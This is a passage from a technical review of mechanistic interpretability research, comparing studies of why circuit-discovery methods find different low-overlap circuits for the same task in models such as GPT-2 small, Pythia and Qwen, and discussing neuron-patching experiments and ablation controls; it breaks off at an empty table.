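3. If there are more than K circuits of size k, two of them must round to the same result, so their sums differ by at most δ in every logit. If there are enough more, some such pair also has low overlap.
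4. If a circuit's logits differ from the full model's by less than half of the model's lead for its top answer, the circuit gives the same answer.

The third step is the pigeonhole principle. With 13 letters and 12 pigeonholes, two letters must share a hole.

The most basic of the argument's several gaps is that two circuits with the same sum match each other but may not match the model, so both could give the same wrong answer. To rule this out, the proof separately assumes that a circuit's logits stay close to the full model's, which is most of what faithfulness means.

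The counting argument also works only for a limited number of prompts. The proof treats each head and each MLP as a single connection, so GPT-2 small has 156 connections and at most 2^156 circuits. K is at least 2^D, because each rounded number has at least two possible values. With two logits per prompt, D reaches 156 at 78 prompts, and from then on the argument can't guarantee a matching pair. The finer graph with 32,491 connections would allow many more prompts, but not an unlimited number. The theorem as stated doesn't depend on this count, because it assumes that a matching pair with low overlap exists.

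The first assumption is doubtful too. A linear approximation around the full model may work for small changes, but a sheaf drops about 96% of the connections. The proof also leaves out normalisation. And the assumption rules out self-repair, since a component that contributes more when another is missing doesn't add a fixed amount. The effects in the three-connection table don't look additive either, since removing a second connection causes a drop of about 68 percentage points and removing the third causes almost none.

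If the assumptions did hold, the theorem would explain why searches find many accurate circuits, but only as a result of the arithmetic of large sums. Searches would find such circuits even if the model had learned only one way to do the task, so the theorem doesn't support the claim that each circuit is a separate mechanism.

### Matching the whole output distribution

How different the circuits look depends heavily on what the search asks them to reproduce. Edge Pruning, another method that learns which connections to keep, originally trains a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary. Xi Chen and colleagues ran it with different random seeds, once with this objective and once with DiscoGP's narrower one, which rewards only the right answer to the task:

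| | IOI, answer only | IOI, whole distribution | Docstring, answer only | Docstring, whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest overlap between two runs | 0.064 | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.344 |
| Connections common to all runs | 35 | 226 | 329 | 1,570 |
| Average connections per circuit | 320 | 499 | 1,749 | 3,428 |
| Accuracy | 98.7% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 88.3% |

On IOI, matching the whole distribution raises the lowest overlap more than fivefold. The circuits also get larger, but size alone doesn't explain the increase, because the overlap between random circuits of these sizes would stay below 0.01. Nearly half of an average circuit now appears in every run, up from about a tenth.

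Xi Chen and colleagues see this stability as an artefact because, they argue, the wider objective keeps connections that shape the rest of the distribution but are unrelated to the task. Yu and colleagues similarly argued in 2024 that a circuit for one task shouldn't be penalised for changes in unrelated predictions. The docstring column gives this view some support, since the larger circuits there are clearly less accurate.

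But the result can equally mean that the narrow objective is too easy to satisfy. Choosing between two names is a binary choice, and many subsets of a large model can get it right. Requiring a circuit to reproduce more of the model's behavior on the same prompts rules most of them out. The paper does not include an intermediate objective that requires a circuit to match the model's margin between the two names, which would directly test whether each low-overlap circuit contains only some of the contributions that add up to that margin.

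### Other methods and models

Methods other than DiscoGP also find circuits with low overlap. ACDC finds different IOI circuits depending on the order in which it visits the heads in a layer, although that order is arbitrary. With replacement values from other prompts, its circuits averaged 353 connections, and 174 connections appeared in every run. With zero ablation, its circuits averaged 2,195 connections, and only 302 appeared in every run. EAP's circuits changed when only the names in the prompts changed. These results show that the methods are unstable, which is a problem whether the model has one mechanism or many.

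There is little evidence from larger models. Besides GPT-2 small, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* covers only Pythia-160M, which is about the same size. In Pythia-160M, twenty penalised IOI sheaves had 39 connections in common out of 11,470, but they averaged 2,215 connections and only 80% accuracy. The original Edge Pruning paper, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), studies models up to CodeLlama-13B, which is more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. Two circuits it compares shared 62.7% of the smaller one's connections, and the shared part alone performed well above chance. That study didn't try to reduce the circuits' overlap, so it can't show whether low-overlap alternatives exist at that scale.

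No one seems to have published a direct reply to Xi Chen and colleagues, but Mahale studied the same model and task, varying the search method, type of ablation, performance measure and other choices that published work has used. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the median overlap between two of these was again 4%. The overlap is low partly because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A 10-connection circuit that lies entirely inside a 250-connection one has an overlap of only 4%.

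Mahale also compared what the circuits do and found an agreement of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism. Many of them come from searches with looser standards than DiscoGP's, so the result may not apply to sheaves with near-perfect accuracy. It does show that researchers have to measure whether two circuits for the same task do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, co-written by Jingcheng Niu, who also co-wrote the Rome paper, tests this by moving circuits from one set of inputs to another.

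## Seventy-five copying circuits in Pythia models

Two circuits for one task can share few connections and still compute the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues keep the task fixed and change only how common the words in the prompt are. They extract circuits for each range of word frequency and test every circuit on the other ranges. The circuits look different but mostly perform about equally well, which suggests that they share one copying mechanism, with somewhat arbitrary extra parts.

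### A task without meaning

Each prompt is a list of unrelated words. It has five words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again. The model should predict the target, because it followed those five words the first time. The task requires the same steps for rare and common words.

Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in Pythia's training data. The lowest band covers roughly 1 to 4 occurrences per million tokens and the highest 54 to 186. Each band has 703 lowercase words, matched for length. A fifth, control condition mixes the bands according to the words' natural frequency. Five Pythia models, five conditions and three independent sets of prompts per condition give 75 circuits.

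The four models from 160M to 1.4B parameters predict the target at least 92.9% of the time. The 70M model predicts it only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the band, so its results deserve less weight.

### How ACDC prunes a model

The circuits come from ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), a method that Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. Here it works as follows:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one, in which five random words replace the repeated five. Save the signal on every connection.
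2. Starting from the output and working backwards, take one connection at a time and give it its signal from the corrupted run. Leave all earlier deletions in place.
3. Compare the resulting next-token probabilities with the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, delete the connection for good. Otherwise keep it.

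(The formula in the paper's main text compares τ with the total divergence instead of the rise. The finished circuits have divergences of 0.2 to 0.7, hundreds of times larger than most of the thresholds, so the rule above must be the one in use.)

Bayat Makou and colleagues chose one threshold per model, using only the control condition. The circuits contain about 31% of the connections in the 70M model and 2.8% in the 1.4B model, which is still about 2,300 connections.

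Redundancy makes step 4 unstable. Suppose connections P and Q carry nearly the same signal, ACDC tests P first, and the threshold is 0.0006. With invented numbers:

| | Common words | Rare words |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from deleting P | 0.0005 | 0.0007 |
| Decision on P | Delete | Keep |
| Rise from then deleting Q | 0.0400 | 0.0004 |
| Decision on Q | Keep | Delete |

A difference of 0.0002 in the first test results in one circuit that includes Q and another that includes P. The two do the same job, but a comparison of the circuits' connections would count the substitution as a difference between rare and common words.

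There is some evidence that the real differences between the circuits are in marginal connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked all connections with EAP-IG, a version of the gradient method EAP that averages gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the normal prompt. A circuit with k connections can then be compared with the top k in this ranking. Connections that ACDC found in all five conditions were mostly well inside the top k. Between 59% and 84% of those it found in only one condition were outside it, which makes them marginal by EAP-IG's ranking.

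### Overlap and transfer

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

Word frequency has a real but very small effect on which connections ACDC selects. Most of the variation also occurs between repeated extractions from the same frequency band. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of connections appear in all three extractions for a band. Even a rerun with identical random seeds can return a slightly different circuit. A researcher who extracted one circuit for rare words and one for common words would find an overlap of 0.37 and might conclude that the model processes them differently, even though two circuits for rare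 words overlap barely more.

The overlap is still far above chance. Two random circuits of this size in the 1.4B model would overlap by about 0.014.

The circuits' accuracy varies much less than their structure. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a circuit on another set of prompts from its own band, it kept 99% to 102% of its accuracy on average. On prompts from other bands, it lost one to three percentage points.

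The averages don't show an exception in the 1.4B model. Its circuits from the two higher bands scored 71.7% on prompts from the two lower bands, while the circuits extracted from those lower bands scored about 83% on their own prompts. The lower-band circuits showed no loss on higher-band prompts, probably because the circuits for rarer words are up to a quarter larger in this model and contain most of what the others contain. The 11-point loss doesn't require a second mechanism, but it means that these particular circuits aren't fully interchangeable.

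### The shared core

Bayat Makou and colleagues next counted how many of the five conditions each connection appears in. They call the connections found in all five the universal core. In the 70M model, this core makes up 74% of an average circuit and on its own keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy. In the 1.4B model, it makes up only 27% of an average circuit and keeps 14% of the accuracy.

The strict core isn't enough, especially in the largest model, where it gets only about 12% of prompts right. Adding the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closes at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. The claim that a shared core recovers nearly all of the performance is based on this larger set, so "shared" means shared by most conditions. The sets also vary somewhat between bands, with an overlap of 0.66 in the 1.4B model.

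The strict core includes most of the known machinery for copying. Previous token heads and induction heads, which also detect the repeated name in the IOI circuit, are much more common in the core than outside it. In the 1.4B model, all 25 heads that attend from the last position to the answer are in the core.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested whether connections specific to one band are useful for every band. They added these connections to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy. In the 1.4B model, accuracy rose by 75.6 points on the connections' own band and 73.3 points on the others, while random connections added only about one point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the connections' own band.

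But in all five models, the gain on the band that the added connections came from equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit. In a separate breakdown, connections found in only one condition account for almost none of that gap. The simplest explanation is that the experiment added everything in the band's circuit outside the strict core, including connections that other bands also use. If so, it repeats the transfer test for whole circuits and is not separate evidence.

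The remaining own-band advantage is 1.6 to 2.9 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to resample ablation because it disappears under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, zero ablation reduces the gains to less than half a point, so little is left to compare.

The results of removing a circuit matter more for the question of multiple mechanisms. In 69 of the 75 cases, the rest of the model got no prompts right, and in the other six it got one of 225. These results show no sign of a second complete route, though interference could have hidden one. Every circuit contains the strict core, so removing any of them also disables the others.

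A shared core with interchangeable extras is therefore different from several disjoint mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their data directly support the claims that extraction is unstable and that a task has no unique smallest circuit. They consider the data compatible with a model that has several independent pathways, but not evidence for one. The low-overlap IOI circuits from the penalised search may be another case of a shared core, since all twenty contain the same 11 connections.

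### Exchanging internal states

Transfer tests compare only final answers, so two different computations could both pass. Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran an interchange test on the full model. They took the residual stream at the last position from a run on one band, inserted it at the same layer in a run on another band, and checked whether the model then output the first prompt's target.

At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time for every pair of conditions in the four larger models. Exchanges within a band worked at most 0.4 percentage points better than exchanges between bands.

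This is good evidence that the model stores the answer in the same format for rare and common words, but weaker evidence about how the model computes it. In most of the models, the best layer was at or near the end, where the residual stream already largely contains the answer, and two different computations could write the same answer in the same format. At the first three layers, the exchange never changed the output to the other prompt's target.

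The model's prediction does settle later for rare words than for common ones, at about 78% to 90% of the way through the layers compared with 61% to 72%. The circuits reproduce this delay, so predictions can apparently settle later on some inputs even when the route through the model is the same.

### Models with two known rules

To check that their test would have found a difference if there were one, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small four-layer transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under the first, the model finds the earlier occurrence of a query token and copies the token that followed it. Under the second, it ignores the rest of the prompt and gives the query's partner from a memorised table.

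Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the table, and ablating the MLPs did the opposite. These six models had two separate routes before anyone searched for circuits, and the same ACDC procedure told the routes apart in all six:

| | Same rule, repeated extraction | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.79 | 0.21 |
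| Accuracy after transfer | almost unchanged | 58% |

The task scores the two rules' answers against each other, so 58% is close to chance. Circuit size alone would produce an overlap of 0.14.

The control shows that the transfer test can fail when it should, but it is an easy case because one rule depends on attention and the other on MLPs. A backup that shares a circuit's early steps and replaces only the last step, as the backup name movers may do, would be much harder to detect this way. Nobody has shown that the procedure would find such a backup in a model trained on ordinary text.

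### Selected connections and selected components

The results above come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this source-level evaluation. If a head feeds ten later components and the search selected one of those connections, the source-level test keeps all ten.

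The strict core of the 1.4B model scores about 12% with only its own connections and about 97% with all the outgoing connections of its components. A source-level test would have made this core look almost complete, although it lacks most of the connections it needs. The 85-point gain is the largest, and the smallest is 22 points, in the 70M model.

Keeping whole components also makes different circuits look more alike. The two main low-overlap IOI circuits have much the same components and differ mostly in the connections between them, so a test that restores all connections between shared components would run two fairly similar networks.

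Miller and colleagues' results for the IOI circuit showed that the coarser test does not always give the higher score. Papers that report a score therefore need to state which connections were active.

### Subject–verb agreement

Copying random words is an unusual task, so Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests with a grammar task. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearer noun is singular. They compared nouns from three frequency bands, matched for length.

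The circuits again differed, but circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as repeated extractions from one band, and slightly more in the 410M model. Circuits were only 0.2 to 1.9 points more accurate on their own band than on the other bands, and the difference was statistically significant in just one of the five models. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the accuracy, this time in the 70M model as well.

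Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger on this task. In four of the five models, circuits from the higher band transferred better to the lower bands than circuits from the lower bands transferred to the higher one. This supports the view that the uneven transfer on the copying task came from circuit size. The replication did not include the interchange test.

### The conflict with *Explanation Multiplicity*

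Mahale reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that circuits for the same task are not functionally interchangeable. The study starts from the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale asks whether two competent analysts using the same tool would submit the same explanation.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and varied the search method, ablation, metric, corrupted prompts, size threshold, prompt variant and random seed. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers contribute most and how many components take part. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement was that the early layers contribute most, and the second most common was that the late layers do. When Mahale held circuit size fixed and left it out of the statements, 27% of pairs still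 differed on the layers.

The claim about interchangeability rests on another measurement. For each pair of circuits, Mahale compared which prompts each one got right. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but circuits with those accuracies would agree on nearly as many by chance. The agreement of 0.015 that Mahale reports is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

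Kappa mostly measures whether two circuits make the same mistakes. Suppose two circuits each get 95% of prompts right and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of prompts, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 0. For many purposes, we would still call these circuits interchangeable.

The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted would also do badly on this test. Kappa was 0.15 to 0.27 for pairs from different bands and near zero for pairs from the same band, even though accuracy transferred almost perfectly within a band. Much of the conflict is therefore about what "interchangeable" means. One study tests whether a circuit keeps its average accuracy on other inputs, and the other tests whether two circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts.

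Kappa also depends on whether both circuits in a pair were tested on the same prompts. In Mahale's study, one of five random seeds selects the prompts. If each circuit was tested on its own prompts, most pairs have no errors that could coincide, and kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits compute. The same problem could explain why kappa is lower within a band than between bands in the copying study, where repeated extractions use separate sets of prompts. Comparing all the circuits on one common set of prompts would settle this.

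Several other differences between the studies probably contribute:

- **Quality of the circuits.** A third of Mahale's usable circuits have only ten connections, and accuracy at the low end is 51%, about what guessing would give. Circuits that can't do the task can hardly share a way of doing it. Kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest and most accurate circuits, however, so this isn't the whole explanation.
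- **Selection.** About half of the usable circuits came from a metric called comprehensiveness, which rewards a circuit for the damage its removal causes. Such a circuit may not work alone.
- **Method.** Mahale used gradient-based searches. On the copying task, EAP-IG circuits as small as ACDC's recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%.
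- **Task and model.** IOI needs several steps and involves heads that oppose the answer, so there are more ways for partial circuits to go wrong than in plain copying. GPT-2 small and Pythia also differ in architecture and training.

Both papers can be right about their own circuits. Mahale shows that an analyst's choices can drastically change the explanation, and the copying study shows that under one method and fairly consistent settings, circuits with different connections can perform the same task about equally well. Neither paper shows that a model contains several independent mechanisms.

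### Variation between sentence templates

Varying word frequency changes the prompts only mildly, because they all keep the same structure. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) studies what happens when the structure changes too.

They first reduce the variation that comes from drawing a new sample of prompts. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the normal one in K steps. If a_k is an activation at step k and g_k is the gradient there, the two scores are

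EAP-IG = [(a_K − a_0) / K] · Σ g_k

CEAP = Σ g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k)

CEAP, their new method, weights each gradient by how much the activation changes during that step. Suppose an activation stays at 0 during the first of two steps, where the gradient is 4, and rises to 3 during the second, where the gradient is 1. Its true effect is about 3, and CEAP gives 0 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 3 × 2.5 = 7.5, because it counts the first step's gradient even though the activation didn't change during that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

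Circuits still differed between templates under better scoring. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Sampling noise can't easily explain the low overlap between groups, because it would also reduce the overlap within each group. They also found template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on two other tasks, indirect object identification (IOI) and completing a range of years.

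In one example, a circuit extracted from one prompt failed on another. The first circuit came from "The senators like to watch television shows and" and the second from "The teachers the parent". The two overlap by 0.13. On the second prompt, the full model favours the correct verb form by 12 percentage points, but the first circuit favoured the wrong form by 22. The second circuit worked reasonably well on the first prompt, favouring the correct form by 26 points, compared with 35 for the full model.

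The copying circuits did not show this kind of failure. But the two prompts may not require the same steps. In the first, the verb agrees with a noun near the start, so the model has to carry information to the end, while in the second it agrees with the last word. Calling both subject–verb agreement doesn't mean that a model should handle them alike.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the possible templates are endless. Their evidence is mostly circuit overlap, which the copying study shows can be very misleading. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten words between the two copies of the prefix, the new circuits in Pythia-160M overlapped with the old ones by only 0.54, but transfer remained at 97%. Testing transfer systematically across templates would show which of the differences Wu and colleagues found affect function.

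They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit can match the model well on average but score terribly on a single prompt. In one case, the error was 20 times the model's own effect. The score divides by that effect, so it becomes extreme when the model hardly reacts to the change in the prompt.

### Models with sparse weights

If ordinary training leaves a model with several overlapping ways to do a task, a different kind of training might force it to use one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

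The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. One circuit, with only nine connections between individual neurons and channels, determines whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end. Some redundancy remained, and in a few cases Gao and colleagues merged duplicate parts by hand to make a circuit easier to read.

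Wu and colleagues tested whether these models also use the same circuit for different templates. The table compares an ordinary model with the sparse model closest to it in loss, which has 3.7 million nonzero weights:

| Average overlap between templates | Ordinary model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Single or double quotation mark | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| "else" or "elif" | 0.39 | 0.39 |

Sparse weights did not reduce the variation. Among the sparse models, circuits for different templates overlapped more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may therefore have been reusing the same few components for every task.

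The comparison may understate the benefit of sparsity. Wu and colleagues gave every circuit about 5.2% of the model's connections, and nearly all the circuits matched the model almost perfectly. If a sparse model needs far fewer connections than that, many of the connections in each circuit are unnecessary, and differences among them would lower the overlap even if the necessary connections were the same.

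## Disjoint groups of neurons that each change the answer

Gao and colleagues trained models to make individual neurons readable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons in ordinary models are already readable. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main function. If so, a researcher might explain a model's answer by naming the few neurons that produced it, but a different group of neurons might explain the answer equally well.

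In one of Goodfire's demonstrations, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, with "Scar". When Goodfire removed 18 "Lion King" neurons, the model answered "Simba" and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Ömer Tekin Yavuz accepts this as a causal experiment with an appropriate control, but points out that it leaves open whether four of the 18 neurons, or four entirely different ones, would have been enough, and whether the group has any effect on other questions. Yavuz says Goodfire's write-up doesn't report how Goodfire chose the group's size or what it replaced the neurons' outputs with. Yavuz did not test those 18 neurons, but studied the same issues with smaller groups in smaller models.

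### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

A group of 12 neurons has 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz did this with two-hop questions, which require using one fact to look up another. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba, called the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar.

For each question, the procedure was:

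1. Check that the model answers the combined question and both of its steps correctly. The margin, here the logit of "Scar" minus that of "Simba", must be at least 1.
2. Run the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and save the neurons' activations at the last token.
3. Use gradients to estimate how much each saved activation would lower the margin if patched into the combined question, and measure the real effect for the top 300 neurons. Keep the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect.
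4. Patch the saved activations into each of the 4,096 subsets in turn. A subset flips the answer if "Simba" ends up ahead of "Scar".

Yavuz wrote 20 questions and tested them on three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models got nearly all the single facts right but answered only 11 or 12 of the combined questions correctly. Their typical mistake was to give the bridge as the answer, so patching pushes them towards an error they already tend to make.

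| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by the 12 chosen neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, median | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Size of the smallest flipping subset, range | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

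The full group was therefore never necessary, and a single neuron was enough in 8 of the 28 flipped cases. In 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer.

These counts depend on a fairly loose criterion, since a flip only means that the bridge's first token has a higher logit than the answer's. When asked which country the Beatles' home city is in, Qwen3-1.7B with all 12 neurons patched wrote "Liverpool, England", which still contains the right answer. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets only by their margins and did not have the models write out answers.

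The Lion King question is a poor example of disjoint subsets. The smallest flipping subset has eight neurons in Llama and seven in Gemma, so two subsets of that size must overlap in a group of 12. In Qwen, four neurons are enough, but the four-neuron subsets that Yavuz checked by generating text all contain the same two neurons.

### Why a low margin produces disjoint subsets

Disjoint flipping subsets were much more common when the model was less confident. They occurred in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at the Qwen results and calls the analysis exploratory. The 28 cases are also not independent, because 18 of them come from seven questions that all three models were asked. Qwen has the largest margins on those seven questions and the fewest disjoint subsets, so other differences between the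 models could contribute to the pattern.

However, the same pattern would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose six neurons each add 1 to the margin for Scar, regardless of what the others do, and patching a neuron removes its contribution. The rest of the model favours Simba by an amount that varies between questions. If that amount is 3.5, the intact margin is 6 − 3.5 = 2.5, and patching any three neurons flips the answer.

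| Intact margin | Neurons to patch for a flip | Most disjoint groups that each flip the answer | Intact neurons needed for "Scar" | Most disjoint groups that each keep "Scar" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

No neuron here is a backup, because none contributes more when another is missing. Yet at a margin of 1.5, three disjoint pairs each flip the answer, and at 3.5, any two groups that flip it overlap. Every row uses the same neurons and differs only in the amount needed to flip the answer.

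The pattern is reversed in the last column, where the margin is 5.5. Any one of the six neurons is enough to keep "Scar" ahead, but flipping the answer requires patching all six. The number of groups that can change an answer therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many can produce it.

Two disjoint flipping groups, G and H, are evidence that neither can produce the answer alone. When Yavuz patches G, the answer changes even though H is intact and the rest of the model is still running, so H was not enough to preserve it. The same holds with G and H reversed. If they were parallel routes in an OR gate, patching either one would not have changed the answer. Each of the low-overlap sheaves found in GPT-2 small, by contrast, had to give the right answer with everything outside it set to zero.

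Patching complicates this a little because it also inserts a competing answer. Across the three models, patching the full group lowered the correct answer's logit by a median of 3.7 and raised the bridge's by 4.1. A route to "Scar" could therefore survive even if the competing answer ends up with a higher logit. Yavuz also replaced the neurons' activations with values from an unrelated two-hop question. This lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% for patching from the matching first step. Roughly half of the effect therefore seems to come from general disruption that does not require the right bridge, although the estimates are very uncertain.

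### How far simple addition explains the results

Adding up the effects of single neurons predicted the effects of subsets fairly well, explaining 84% to 90% of the variance, but a subset's actual effect was typically only about 80% of the predicted effect. In the toy model, two disjoint groups can each flip the answer only if the whole group's effect is more than twice the margin. On the seven questions shared by all three models, the whole group's median effect in Gemma was 1.80 times the margin, so at most three questions could have exceeded twice the margin, yet five had disjoint subsets that each flipped the answer.

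The effects therefore can't simply add up. They may saturate, so that patching a few neurons has much of the effect of patching the full group, or some of the 12 neurons may raise the margin when patched and partly cancel the others. Saturation would be a weak form of redundancy in the neurons' ability to change the answer, rather than in their ability to produce it.

Yavuz also tested 2,112 pairs of neurons for interaction terms and found only 22 above the threshold. The experiment used a low-precision number format, and the threshold was three times the measured noise, or 1.5 logits in the noisiest case. Many interactions below this threshold could still add up to the 20% shortfall.

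Rounding also affected the main result. Exact ties between the two logits are common in this format, and Yavuz at first counted a tie as a flip. A stricter rule that excluded ties reduced the number of Qwen questions with disjoint subsets from four to three.

### A group that passes the random-neuron test

The usual control for a demonstration like Goodfire's is to intervene on random neurons. This rules out the possibility that any group of the same size would have the same effect. A second experiment by Yavuz shows that the control rules out little else.

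Qwen3-0.6B had to choose the capital of a country from two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". For each of ten questions, Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing the group lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The group's effect was almost exactly the sum of the individual neurons' effects, and zeroing the group had similar effects on rephrased questions. Zeroing a group chosen on these ten questions lowered the margin by 24% on ten new ones.

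A researcher might conclude that these neurons help the model recall capitals. But when Yavuz replaced their activations with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less:

| Replacement for the 12 neurons' activations | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| Zero | 27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from another question with the same correct letter | 0% |
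| Values from another question with the other correct letter | −1% |

The activations hardly differ between questions. A neuron typically deviated from its average by 0.12, compared with a typical activation of 2.53. Zeroing the group therefore removes a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and there is no evidence that this signal contains anything about Paris.

One neuron in layer 14 had the largest individual effect on all ten questions, and still did when the two options swapped places. A constant output would favour the same letter every time, so it can't directly favour the right one. The neuron presumably works through later layers or the final normalisation, perhaps by making the model respond more strongly to evidence from elsewhere.

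The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this 1* reports the same problem with an attention head in Gemma-2-2B. Zeroing the head reduced a learned feature's activation by 57%, while replacing the head's output with its average raised the activation by 7%. The experiment was small and covered one layer, but the discrepancy appeared in all three training runs of the tool that extracts the features.

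Yavuz calls this use of resample ablation a content-matched control. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing findings against explicit alternatives. In the capitals experiment, the alternative is that the group supplies a constant, which a comparison with random neurons can't test.

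The two-hop groups do better on such controls. Values from another question disrupted the answer, as described above, so these neurons carry something that varies between questions. Yavuz also patched each group on the other two-hop questions, using activations from those questions' own first steps. This lowered the margin by a median of only 9% to 18%. When the original question was rephrased, by contrast, the subsets' ranking by effect stayed almost the same. The groups are therefore fairly specific to their questions, even if part of their effect is unrelated to the bridge.

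### Selection and scale

The subset test covers only 12 neurons, which Yavuz selected because they matter individually, so it would tend to miss dormant backups and the senders of OR gates. It also covers only the last token, although much of the computation that finds the bridge may happen at earlier positions. If every pair of flipping subsets overlaps, there is no disjoint alternative among these 12 neurons, but there may be one among the model's many thousands of others.

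It is also unclear whether such small groups would be enough in larger models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's companion paper, removed the weakest 92.2% of the activations it studied in a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 models of different sizes and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them per token. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

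In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths, most of them through neurons for related concepts. The small subsets in Yavuz's study are consistent with this, because changing a model's answer may take fewer neurons for a two-hop question than for a simple fact. Two-hop questions have a ready-made wrong answer that the models often give anyway, and patching actively promotes it.

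Yavuz, the study's only author, describes its numbers as pilot-scale estimates. Each model answered at most 11 suitable questions, and each question had only one random control group. The evidence that small subsets of neurons can flip an answer is still fairly strong, since such subsets appeared in all three model families and random neurons never flipped an answer. The link with confidence needs to be tested on new questions, with a cut-off fixed beforehand. Ideally, that test would also count how many disjoint groups can preserve the right answer.

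## How to test and word a circuit claim when backups may exist

In the two-hop experiments, a group of neurons that could change an answer was not necessarily one that could produce it. Attention heads raise the same problem. A circuit diagram easily hides it, because readers may take one diagram as the answer to three different questions. For the last step of the IOI task, where the model copies the right name to the output, the answers are:

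| Question | Experiment | Answer for name moving |
|---|---|---|
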